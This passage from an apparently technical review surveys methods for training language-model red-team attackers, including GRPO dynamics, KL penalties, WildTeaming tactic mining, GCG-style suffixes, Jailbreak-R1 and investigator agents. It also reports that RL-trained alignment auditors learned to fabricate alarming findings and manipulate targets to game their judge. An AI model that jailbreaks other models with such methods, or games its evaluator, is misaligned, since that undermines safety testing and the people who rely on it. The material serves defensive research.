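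Tava also compared each attack with its nearest neighbour among the attacks on the same request in the previous iteration. If the neighbour had succeeded, the new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same in all three versions, including the one with a frozen defender, and it didn't shrink after a defender update. From the first iteration onward, the successful attacks were also more alike than the full set of attacks.

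In the co-trained version, the most common opening had a similar advantage. Over the last six iterations, attacks that began with it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words, so the attacker had largely abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time.

GRPO's formula explains how such a small gap can have such a large effect. If the common opening accounts for half of the attacks, the average success rate is 57%, and attacks with the opening get an average advantage of about +0.10 while the others get about −0.10. Once the opening accounts for 87% of attacks, the average success rate rises to nearly 61%. Attacks with the opening then get about +0.03, and the others get about −0.18. This is close to what Tava recorded. From iteration 17, the common opening had an average advantage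 near zero, and for the next few iterations the alternatives averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. At that stage, training discourages attacks that work about half the time because attacks with the common opening work slightly more often.

The KL penalty ought to resist this, since the reference model still writes varied attacks. For the penalized objective given earlier, the best possible attacker has the form

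$$\pi^*(a\mid g)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid g)\,e^{\,r(g,a)/\beta}.$$

If one attack's chance of success is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. Tava used $\beta=0.005$, which gives $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion. Bullwinkel and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for their attacker, which gives only 2.7 for a 10-point gap but about 400 for a 60-point gap. These figures are only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and a short training run stops well before the optimum. Still, they show that a penalty strong enough to preserve variety also holds back much of the learning.

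Tava therefore proposes that some attacks have a small, lasting edge, and that a reward for success alone keeps amplifying it. The evidence fits this account but doesn't settle it, because each version ran only once. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings for their first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point. The frozen version's early narrowing is harder to attribute to chance, though nobody has repeated it. Its diversity at iteration 12 was 0.496, well below all four runs with a changing defender, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.89.

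The study also relied on a single classifier as judge, and no human checked its decisions. The advantage might reflect a weakness in the defender or the classifier's bias toward certain kinds of reply. Tava did not measure whether each update made previously successful attacks more probable. A direct test would be to change the reward and check whether the narrowing stops.

#### Variety in words and variety in ideas

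Falling entropy may make attacks alike, so Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to raise it with a bonus modelled on the one in *PISmith*. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker commits to a framing. Embedding diversity rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but success fell from 84% to 73%. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A slightly stronger bonus made its text incoherent. Another method, which balances the changes in entropy across tokens, left both success and diversity about the same.

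Token entropy measures how many ways the attacker might continue a sentence, and it can word the same cover story in many ways. So the entropy bonus can help an attacker keep searching until it finds an attack that works, as it did for Yin and colleagues, without helping it look for a different one afterwards.

The attacks from Padmakumar and colleagues' general-purpose attacker, Qwen3-8B, narrowed much less, possibly because of its training prompts. Each of the 36,220 prompts combined one goal, ranging from insults to software product keys, with a specific example of the behaviour and a suggested disguise. A larger model wrote the examples and disguises.

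Training raised this attacker's success from 34% to 85% and left its successful attacks only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, a smaller loss than Tava found. But much of that variety came from the prompts, which each contained a different disguise that pushed the attacker towards a different attack. Padmakumar's team also measured variety across attacks written from different prompts, while Tava compared repeated attempts from the same prompt. An attacker could follow varied instructions well and still repeat itself whenever it had to choose a strategy on its own.

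The team also tried rewarding diversity directly, using a simple version of the novelty rewards that other projects have developed further. They collected attacks from the untrained model and rewarded the attacker for producing attacks unlike them. In one configuration, this slightly reduced success on familiar goals, but it raised success on new ones and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. When the team added the diversity reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the compute to try other weights, so better tuning might have prevented the collapse.

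Their diversity term also measures distance only from a fixed set of old attacks, not from the attacker's other new ones. An attacker could therefore earn the full bonus with new attacks that are all alike, as long as they differ enough from the old ones.

### Fooling the judge

A narrow attacker may have found a real weakness in the target, or it may have found one in the judge. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with simple detectors as judges. One goal was to make the target write malware. Telling malware from legitimate code is very hard, so the detector only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script "for security purposes", and it was rewarded even though the target replied with ordinary code.

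The team saw little of this in the general-purpose attacker, which trained on many goals with a language model judging each reply against a written rubric. They suggest that the detailed prompts and the variety of judges limited it. That seems plausible, since a trick that satisfies one rubric will often fail another. It also means that a high success rate deserves the most suspicion when the attacker was trained on one goal with one detector.

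A language model judge makes subtler mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 274 cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had recorded a success but its written reasons hinted that the target had broken some other rule. One author reviewed all of them and concluded that the attacker had not achieved its assigned goal in any case. Suppose the goal is to get a banking assistant to approve a forbidden transaction, and the assistant instead reveals a customer's phone number. That is a real failure, but rewarding the attacker for the leak trains it as if it had made progress towards getting the transaction approved.

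On one task, the bank also earned reward by leaving out required information. The task was to write a message containing a specified piece of personal information that a privacy filter would not detect. A message without the information always passes the filter, so the system has to check that the information is present before it gives any reward. This check can also fail. In a test on 800 attacks, an older language model check accepted 13.5% of messages that lacked the information, and the best newer one accepted 2.5%. A check that is too strict rejects messages in which the information is present but cleverly disguised.

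Liu and colleagues warn that a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. Their 274 cases show that false rewards occur, but not whether training made them more frequent. The cases also can't show how common false rewards are, because the team looked specifically for suspicious ones. To show exploitation, one would have to check a random sample at several stages of training and find that the share of false successes rises.

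Replacing the judge is difficult because a model trained on its labels can also learn its mistakes, and high agreement between the two won't reveal them. The bank's team trained a small, fast model on labels from Opus, and it agreed with Opus on 92% of held-out cases. A separate commercial model agreed with Opus on only 80% of cases but correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false successes.

#### When auditors learn to invent findings

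The clearest recent example of a model learning to game its judge comes from alignment auditing, a task closely related to red teaming. An *alignment auditor* is a language model that questions another model over many turns to find out whether that model has hidden or harmful tendencies. Unlike an attacker, which only has to make the target fail once, an auditor has to reach a true conclusion about the target. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as an auditor.

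The first two rewards were *pointwise*, meaning the judge scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the target's behaviour looked, using ordinary production models as targets. The other used targets with a secret behaviour planted in their system prompts and gave a yes-or-no score.

The auditors learned to game both the concern score and the yes-or-no score by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions that their investigations had not established. Under the concern score, the auditor increasingly pressed the target to confess, and some of its investigations failed outright. Under the yes-or-no score, it became aggressive and manipulative. If the judge rewards alarming findings, provoking an alarming reply is easier than finding a tendency the target already had.

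Rosu and Wang then switched to a *pairwise* reward, in which the judge saw two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decided which was better. They found this more robust but offer little explanation. One likely reason is that when the target is the same, a difference in quality has to come from the auditing. With a pointwise concern score, an auditor can do well because its target happens to be alarming, or because it pushed an ordinary target into saying something alarming. In a pairwise comparison, if one auditor extracts a dramatic confession and the other asks neutral questions and finds no sign of the behaviour, the second transcript gives the judge a reason to doubt the confession.

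With comparisons, the judge also doesn't need to keep a consistent scale. When it decides whether an investigation deserves a 6 or an 8, confident language can sway the score, and small errors like this add up over thousands of updates. Choosing between two transcripts is often easier, and it can separate investigations that would have received the same score, much as comparing failed attacks did for Chen and colleagues. But a judge biased toward long or confident reports will still favor them when comparing pairs.

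Pairwise rewards also left a loophole. If every target in training has a planted behaviour, an auditor that always reports one is never wrong to do so. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include targets with no hidden behaviour, which made up half of each training batch in their best configuration. After three passes through the data, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism score of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward didn't target realism separately. The skills carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning.

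Rosu and Wang grouped 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that, even with the better reward, their best auditor had converged on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the target's replies. Auditors trained against several families of target models kept a wider range of strategies. Controlled experiments are far better than forcing confessions, but an auditor that relies on them may still miss problems that such experiments are bad at finding.

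## What can an attacker learn from examples, and where do they come from?

Example attacks may ease both the slow start and the repetition of reward-only training. How much they help depends on what they contain and who or what wrote them.

### What an example teaches

The most basic thing an attacker model can learn from examples is to attack at all. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which studies multi-turn jailbreaks, found that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried refused to act as the attacker. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright, which also broke the structured output that the system needed (tactics, a plan, reasoning and the next prompt). At other times it filled in the fields but never wrote a real attack, so the conversation continued for many turns to no purpose. Software can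 enforce the format, but the empty attacks are harder to get rid of, and a tester who sees only the final score could mistake their failure for evidence that the target is robust. The team ended up using only Qwen-3 models as attackers.

Commercial testers have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful. For a test of Meta's Llama Scout, the firm therefore used Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, as both attacker and judge.

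Fine-tuning on examples can overcome an attacker model's refusals even if the examples contain no attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) "unlocked" its attackers by fine-tuning them on nearly 1,500 harmful examples, then checked the result by sending them harmful requests directly. Such examples teach a model to give harmful answers itself, whereas examples of attacks teach it to get them from another model. If researchers measure the benefit of imitating attacks by comparing the trained attacker with one that still refuses half its tasks, the gain may come entirely from the trained attacker's greater willingness to attempt them. Harmful outputs can become attack examples if the trainer reverses each prompt-response pair, so that the model learns to write the prompt from the response, as some "investigator agents" do.

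An attacker can also learn from its own outputs to refuse less and follow the required format. *MJ* (2026), another multi-turn project, started each of the attacker's outputs with fixed text that encouraged the right format and made refusals less likely. It then fine-tuned the attacker on ten valid outputs for each harmful behaviour. The filter checked the format and removed outright refusals, but didn't check whether the attacks worked. This stage makes the attacker do reliably what it could already do with the help of the fixed text, but adds no new ideas.

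An attacker can learn more from whole conversations. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used a small open model, Zephyr-7B, to play both attacker and target in 397 conversations, with written reasoning. Without fine-tuning on these, the attacker often refused and could not go on to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also taught it to think about the exchange so far before writing its next message. But since one model played both sides, the simulated target may have given in more easily than a real one would.

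Willingness and format don't give an attacker a *repertoire*, a range of attack families to choose from. Some teams write one from known strategies, as in *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), which used about 2,000 generated examples. Others collect attacks from people, search programs or the attacker's own earlier successes.

### Attacks written by people

Chatbot users have written many jailbreaks without being asked. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, mined two large public conversation logs for them. One was *WildChat* (2024), a log of a million ChatGPT conversations in which automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic.

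WildTeaming took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training. The researchers kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the whole set and add any new tactics it found. GPT-4 labelled 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by similar definition into 5,688 clusters.

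The figure of 5,688 depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one, so it doesn't mean users had invented that many families of attack. The catalogue of prompt injection techniques described earlier has only 34 entries. The team found more clusters in the logs than in any other source it examined, but the logs also supplied far more prompts. The user jailbreaks contained 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with 4.6 for PAIR, an automated attacker that works by trial and error, and 6.6 for DAN, a set of jailbreak templates.

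The filters also excluded multi-turn attacks, and probably excluded attacks disguised so well that the moderation tool missed both the prompt and the reply. Each prompt had to work only against a weak model, so its inclusion is little evidence that it would work against a strong one.

WildTeaming picks a few of these tactics at random and asks an ordinary language model to apply them to a harmful request, without training it on them. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, this succeeded on 79.9% of requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. The gap was much larger when each method had to find several different attacks on the same request. Averaged over finding one to five distinct attacks in 30 attempts, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. The human tactics therefore gave the attacker more ways to break each request but barely increased the number of requests it could break.

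The researchers also released WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs written by language models. They built it to make target models safer, so it includes plain harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. Only the disguised harmful prompts are examples of attacks.

A fixed repertoire can also limit what an attacker finds. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticises WildTeaming for combining tactics at random and ignoring which combinations have worked. The team, from the bank Capital One, trained a small network to choose from the 13,311 tactics in WildJailbreak. The network's success rate against three open models was more than double WildTeaming's. But according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the successes fell into categories the dataset's creators had already documented. The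 network had learned to use the known tactics more efficiently.

Companies also pay people to attack their models. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites two early efforts. Anthropic collected 42,000 prompts from more than 100 crowdworkers, and Meta had over 350 people write attacks on Llama 2 for several months. Paid exercises and red-teaming competitions, such as OpenAI's bounty scheme described earlier, can record the goal and result of every attempt, including failures. But the organisers choose the goals, and a bounty for each success probably encourages people to reuse a trick that works.

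### Attacks found by search

A search program can find attacks that no person would write, but it may need an hour or more for each request. A model trained to imitate those attacks can write new ones in seconds.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) builds on GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 search method that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG changes the string step by step to make the target model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and the result is usually gibberish. It keeps only the string with the best score. Liao and Sun found that this score doesn't reliably predict success, because a target can give the agreeing reply a high probability overall and still start with a refusal. When they tested every string the search had tried, they found thousands of working attacks that GCG had discarded, and success on 30 requests against Llama 2 rose from 20% to 77%.

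They then ran the search on 445 requests and trained a model on the successful strings. The search had found nothing that worked against Llama 2 for 127 requests, so the training set covered only the other 318. The trained attacker could write 200 strings for a new request in about four seconds, and at least one of them worked for 99 of 100 test requests, 56 of which came from the group where the search had failed. An attacker that learns by imitating successes on easier requests can therefore also succeed on harder ones.

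But every attack was of one kind, gibberish added to a request. The strings scored as diverse because Liao and Sun measured how many characters differed. A trained attacker was also not essential. A search for strings that work on several requests at once produced 257 of them, and for 94% of the test requests, at least one worked. The trained attacker took six minutes for the 100 test requests, while separate searches took 122 hours. At that rate, the searches behind the training data would have taken more than 500 hours, so training an attacker saves time only if testers use it many times.

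*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) combines search and imitation in a loop that produces readable attacks. The attacker proposes next tokens for an addition to the harmful request. The program scores each by how likely the target is then to agree and how natural the text is, keeps the most promising versions, and repeats for up to 30 tokens. Finished attacks go into a store that favours successful ones, and the attacker trains on samples from it. This training improves the tokens the attacker proposes, which improves the next search. The method needs the target's token probabilities but not its weights.

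The team also tried an imitation stage before the loop, training the attacker on attacks that the search had found against Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. They then ran the loop against each target. The table gives success within ten attempts on requests held out from training.

| Target | Loop only | Imitation, then loop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7% | 46.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% | 74.7% |
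| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 100% |

The examples made a large difference only against Llama 2, the hardest target, where the attacker's own search rarely found anything to imitate. The gain can't come from making the attacker more willing to write attacks, because it was a base model without chat or safety training, but some of it may come from the additional training. The judge only looked for refusal phrases. A stricter judge reduced success rates by 10–15% but didn't change the methods' ranking.

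Paulus and colleagues also tried PPO, the older reinforcement learning method. It learned to break a single request but made no progress on the full training set. They suggest that the attacker had too many possible tokens at each step, about 32,000, and too few successes. The search also had far more information than PPO, because it could score more than 5,000 partial attacks while writing one 30-token attack, whereas PPO received one score for each complete attack. Reward-only attackers later succeeded, so the failure reflects PPO in that set-up more than reinforcement learning in general.

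### An attacker's own successes

An attacker can also produce its own examples. Ge and colleagues at Meta wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand, each with a topic and a style of attack, and used 1,700 of them for training. They first trained the attacker on pairs of prompts with the same topic and style, so that it learned to write a prompt similar to the one it was given.

In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its previous successes, the target answered and a reward model scored the answers for safety. The attacker then trained on the variations that had worked, and the target trained on its own safe and helpful answers. The attacker's success rate over the four rounds was 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2%. The team stopped after the fourth round because the attacker had too few successes to train on.

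The target was improving, so the decline doesn't show that the attacker got worse. On a separate set of human-written attacks, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.7% before the first round to 6.9% after the last. But the method is biased towards familiar attacks, because the attacker learns to stay close to earlier ones and a family of attacks with no successes in one round adds no new examples to the next. Ge's team suggest bringing in attacks from people or other methods once the attacker runs out.

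### Why examples spread probability and rewards concentrate it

The mathematics of the two objectives helps explain why an attacker trained on examples tends to keep many families and one trained on a reward tends to drop them. Fitting examples minimizes the *forward* KL divergence from the distribution of the data, $p_{\text{data}}$, to the attacker:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_a p_{\text{data}}(a)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

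The divergence is averaged over the data, so it increases when the attacker assigns too little probability to attacks that appear there. If a family makes up 5% of the examples and the attacker assigns it a probability of 0.01%, that family adds $0.05\log 500$, or about 0.31, to the divergence. If the attacker assigns it zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a distribution that it aims for, the optimum from the previous section. To derive it, fix a goal, add the condition that the attacker's probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative of the objective to zero. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, this gives $\log\pi^*(a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)+r(a)/\beta+\text{constant}$, or, with the constant written out,

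$$\pi^*(a\mid g)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid g)\,e^{r(g,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'\mid g)\,e^{r(g,a')/\beta}}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This divergence is an average over the attacker's own outputs. An attack that it never writes adds nothing to the average, so omitting a whole family of attacks may increase the divergence only slightly.

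An example shows what this does to rare families. Suppose every attack in families A and B has a 60% chance of success, and everything else the attacker writes fails. The reference model writes A 9.9% of the time and B 0.1%. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies both by $e^{0.6/0.1}=e^6$, or about 403, and the rest by $e^0=1$. The weights are therefore 39.9 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.9 for the rest, or about 41.2 in total. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities after training. Now suppose an imitation stage first changes the reference model so that it writes A and B 5% of the time each.

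| | Reference model | After RL | Reference model with imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 9.9% | 97% | 5% | 49% |
| Family B | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 49% |
| Everything else | 90% | 2% | 90% | 2% |

Both attackers succeed about 59% of the time, so we can't distinguish them by success rate. But the effective number of families is about 1.06 for the first and 2 for the second. Family B works as well as A, yet without imitation it remains 99 times rarer, because equal rewards preserve the reference model's ratio of A to B.

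The second result depends on using the imitation-trained model as the reference. If the penalty is still measured against the original model, the optimum is again 97% and 1%, and imitation changes only where training starts. The examples must also be balanced, because fitting copies the proportions in the data. A collection with 99 attacks from A for every one from B would not help B.

Imitation also doesn't protect a family that works slightly less well, since training still amplifies small gaps in success. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, both start with a 5% share of attacks, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training ends with A at about 71% and B at about 26%.

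Training may narrow the attacker even more than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model can't and $\beta$ is small, a higher success rate outweighs closeness to the reference model. The easiest way for a language model to succeed reliably is to learn one successful output token by token, so training tends to favor fewer and fewer outputs.

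A family that starts with zero probability stays there, since 403 times zero is zero. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is weak for red teaming, because Family B satisfies it with a probability of 1%, yet a tester who samples 50 attacks would probably not see B. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but an attacker that would write a family once in a billion attempts will practically never be rewarded for it. Examples can raise that probability before reinforcement learning begins.

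Examples can also lower the probability of attack families they leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that supervised training can pull probability away from what a model already knew to fit new data, while reinforcement learning often leaves more of that knowledge intact. An imitation stage therefore spreads probability over the families in its examples, possibly taking it from others that the original model would have written.

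### Attacks that take several turns

An attacker's mistakes affect the rest of the conversation. Its examples show how the expert (whoever or whatever produced them) conducted conversations. If the attacker makes a clumsy request on turn two and the target responds more cautiously, the conversation no longer resembles those examples, so the attacker is more likely to make another mistake.

Research on *behaviour cloning*, the standard name for supervised imitation of an expert's actions, has studied this problem since long before chatbots. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice in a situation that the expert would reach, and let each of $T$ steps cost at most 1. Then the total cost $J$ satisfies

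$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T^2\epsilon.$$

For a ten-turn attack with $\epsilon=2\%$, the bound allows two extra mistakes. The attacker can expect about one wrong turn per conversation if it never recovers from its first mistake, and 0.2 if it always recovers immediately.

Ross and colleagues proposed a correction called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these answers together with all the earlier examples, and the process repeats. With DAgger, the extra loss grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

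*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language model agents trained by imitation moved further from the situations the expert had encountered as a task went on, and proposed a correction modelled on DAgger. It didn't test attackers. For red teaming, the expert would be a skilled person or a stronger attacker who writes the next message in every conversation that goes off course. People are expensive, and a strong commercial model may refuse to do this.

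Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer a more hopeful analysis. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use, and looked at errors over whole sequences instead of single steps. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the gap between expert and learner is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

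where $n$ is the number of example conversations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner could choose from. The number of turns doesn't appear. If the judge gives one score of 0 or 1 at the end, $R=1$, and a ten-turn attack need not require more examples than a two-turn attack. Without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this in general.

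The result requires the learner to share what it learns across steps, which a single language model does. It also requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful for attack examples because many people with different habits may have written them, and some may have relied on knowledge that the attacker lacks. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the model can't represent the expert, the error can grow with the length of the sequence, and that efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better in the worst case. These guarantees also compare learner and expert in the same environment, so they don't cover a new target that responds differently from the one in the examples.

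Reinforcement learning does not need an expert's corrections, because the attacker trains on its own conversations with the target and the judge only has to score them. That may be why 397 invented conversations were enough for the imitation stage described earlier. The attacker had to learn from them to write plausible attacks over several turns, and it could then learn from the reward how the real target responds.

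## What changes when an attacker is trained on examples before reinforcement learning?

Researchers have trained attackers on examples first and then on a reward since the start of automated red teaming with language models. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind looked for questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher as the attacker, and trained a smaller version of it to judge whether a reply was offensive.

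The simplest of their four attackers was Gopher with a prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone. This is called *zero-shot* generation because the prompt contains no examples. The team sampled half a million questions this way, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. For the *few-shot* attacker, they put five of the zero-shot questions in each prompt, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised attacker, they fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions, stopping after one pass through the data to preserve variety. They trained the last attacker by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, starting from this fine-tuned model.

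Few-shot prompting drew more offensive replies than zero-shot and kept about the same diversity. Fine-tuning did about as well as few-shot prompting but with less variety, so training on thousands of examples achieved no more than showing the model five at a time. That may be because Gopher had generated all the examples itself. Reinforcement learning was far more effective. With the weakest penalty tested, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as a set written by paid human testers.

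The classifier also rated 36% of the human questions as offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for zero-shot generation. People and models were therefore probably finding different failures. The team started reinforcement learning only from the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from their results what the fine-tuning contributed.

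### Jailbreak-R1 with and without examples

*Jailbreak-R1*, a project led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, tests that contribution most directly. It compares an attacker trained with an imitation stage to another, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, trained without it. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and were otherwise trained the same way.

The 2,000 examples for the imitation stage began as jailbreaks from the WildTeaming project. The team discarded any that were very long or no longer matched their harmful goal, grouped the rest by similarity, and picked a varied 2,000. They did not filter the jailbreaks by whether they worked. The team then showed each jailbreak to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attacker's base model, with a new goal and asked it for an attack on that goal and the reasoning behind it. The resulting examples used other people's ideas but the base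 model's wording, which kept them close to text the attacker might have written anyway.

In the second stage, a warm-up, the attacker trained on rewards without a target model. It wrote six attacks for each of 1,000 goals. An attack earned one point if a small classifier labeled it as still pursuing the goal, and up to one more point for differing from the other attacks on the same goal. This was meant to make the attacker explore before success could narrow the range of attacks it tried.

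The third stage introduced the target. A successful attack earned one point plus the diversity bonus, and a failed attack earned nothing. To avoid long runs of failures, the team used a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that get harder. They made three weakened versions of the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers for one, two or three passes. The attacker trained against the weakest first. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, only 6% of groups of six attacks contain a success, but if the chance is 20%, 74% of groups do. When the team trained against the original target without the curriculum, the reward did not rise steadily.

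Both versions of the attacker had the curriculum and the diversity reward, which already address the slow start and the repetition. The comparison therefore measures what examples add to those two remedies, and examples might add more to plain reinforcement learning.

| Target | Success without examples | Success with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 62.0% |
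| Claude 3.5 | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The reported averages are 55.9% without examples and 65.2% with them, slightly below the averages calculated from these figures. The diversity score, which combines wording and embeddings, ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 without examples and from 0.96 to 0.99 with them. A diversity reward evidently didn't make up for the missing examples. The reward compares six attacks the attacker has just written, so it can favour a rare family only when one of the six belongs to that family. In the earlier example of two equally good families, the rare one stayed rare for a related reason.

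The attacker without examples did better against Vicuna, but only by two points. The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 goals, so the difference would be four goals and could easily be chance. Vicuna, a 2023 model, is also so easy to break that examples could add little. But the target's difficulty doesn't fully explain how much examples helped. They added only 5 points against Claude 3.5 and 16.5 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the attacker without examples did about equally well against both.

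#### Fewer attempts per success

Jailbreak-R1-Zero also needed fewer attempts per success, an average of 1.72 compared with 2.05, with a limit of five. This difference may only reflect which goals each attacker achieved, so it isn't necessarily evidence against imitation.

Suppose the success rates in the table also allow five attempts per goal. Then the average number of attempts must exclude failures, since Zero couldn't average 1.72 if it used all five attempts on the 44% of goals where it fails. Out of 100 goals, Zero would achieve about 56 in 96 attempts, and the attacker trained on examples would achieve about 65 in 134. If both were equally quick on the first 56, the extra nine took about four attempts each, as expected for hard goals. Adding five attempts for each failure brings the totals to 317 for Zero and 308 for the attacker trained on examples. The ranking then reverses, with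 Zero using 5.7 attempts per success and the other attacker 4.7.

Either way, these attempts were made during testing, so they don't measure how many attacks each version needed during training, which is what sample efficiency usually means.

#### What the examples may have taught

The examples contained reasoning as well as attacks, so the imitation stage may have helped by teaching the attacker to plan. In a side experiment, using only a prompt to make the model think before writing an attack brought no improvement. After fine-tuning on examples with reasoning, thinking made the attacks clearly more successful. Training another attacker on the same attacks without the reasoning, then applying the same reinforcement learning, would help separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the example attacks.

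The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the testing method. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* gave Jailbreak-R1 one attempt per goal and counted only replies that GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 27% of goals against GPT-4o and 5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 62% and 47% in the original tests. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran it against GPT-4.1-mini and found 15.1% success on the first attempt but 93.5% within 50. A varied attacker should gain a lot from extra attempts, and this one did. Both retests covered only the version trained on examples first, so they don't show whether the nine-point gap would hold under a different judge.

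### Investigator agents

Jailbreak-R1's examples were attacks, but *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) mostly used ordinary conversations. Its attacker, the *investigator*, receives a reply the tester wants to see and has to write a prompt that will produce it.

Such a prompt is hard to find, but training examples are easy to collect by sending prompts to the target and recording its replies. The team did this with 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, the log of ChatGPT conversations, using Llama-3.1 8B as the target. They then fine-tuned the investigator to write each prompt when given its reply. The investigator learned to write prompts on the right topic, such as education for a reply about teaching strategies, but these prompts often failed to produce the exact reply.

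#### Direct preference optimisation

To make the investigator more reliable, the team used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. For each wanted reply $y$, the investigator writes several prompts. The team takes two of them and checks which makes the target more likely to write $y$. Call the better prompt $a^+$ and the worse one $a^-$. DPO then maximizes

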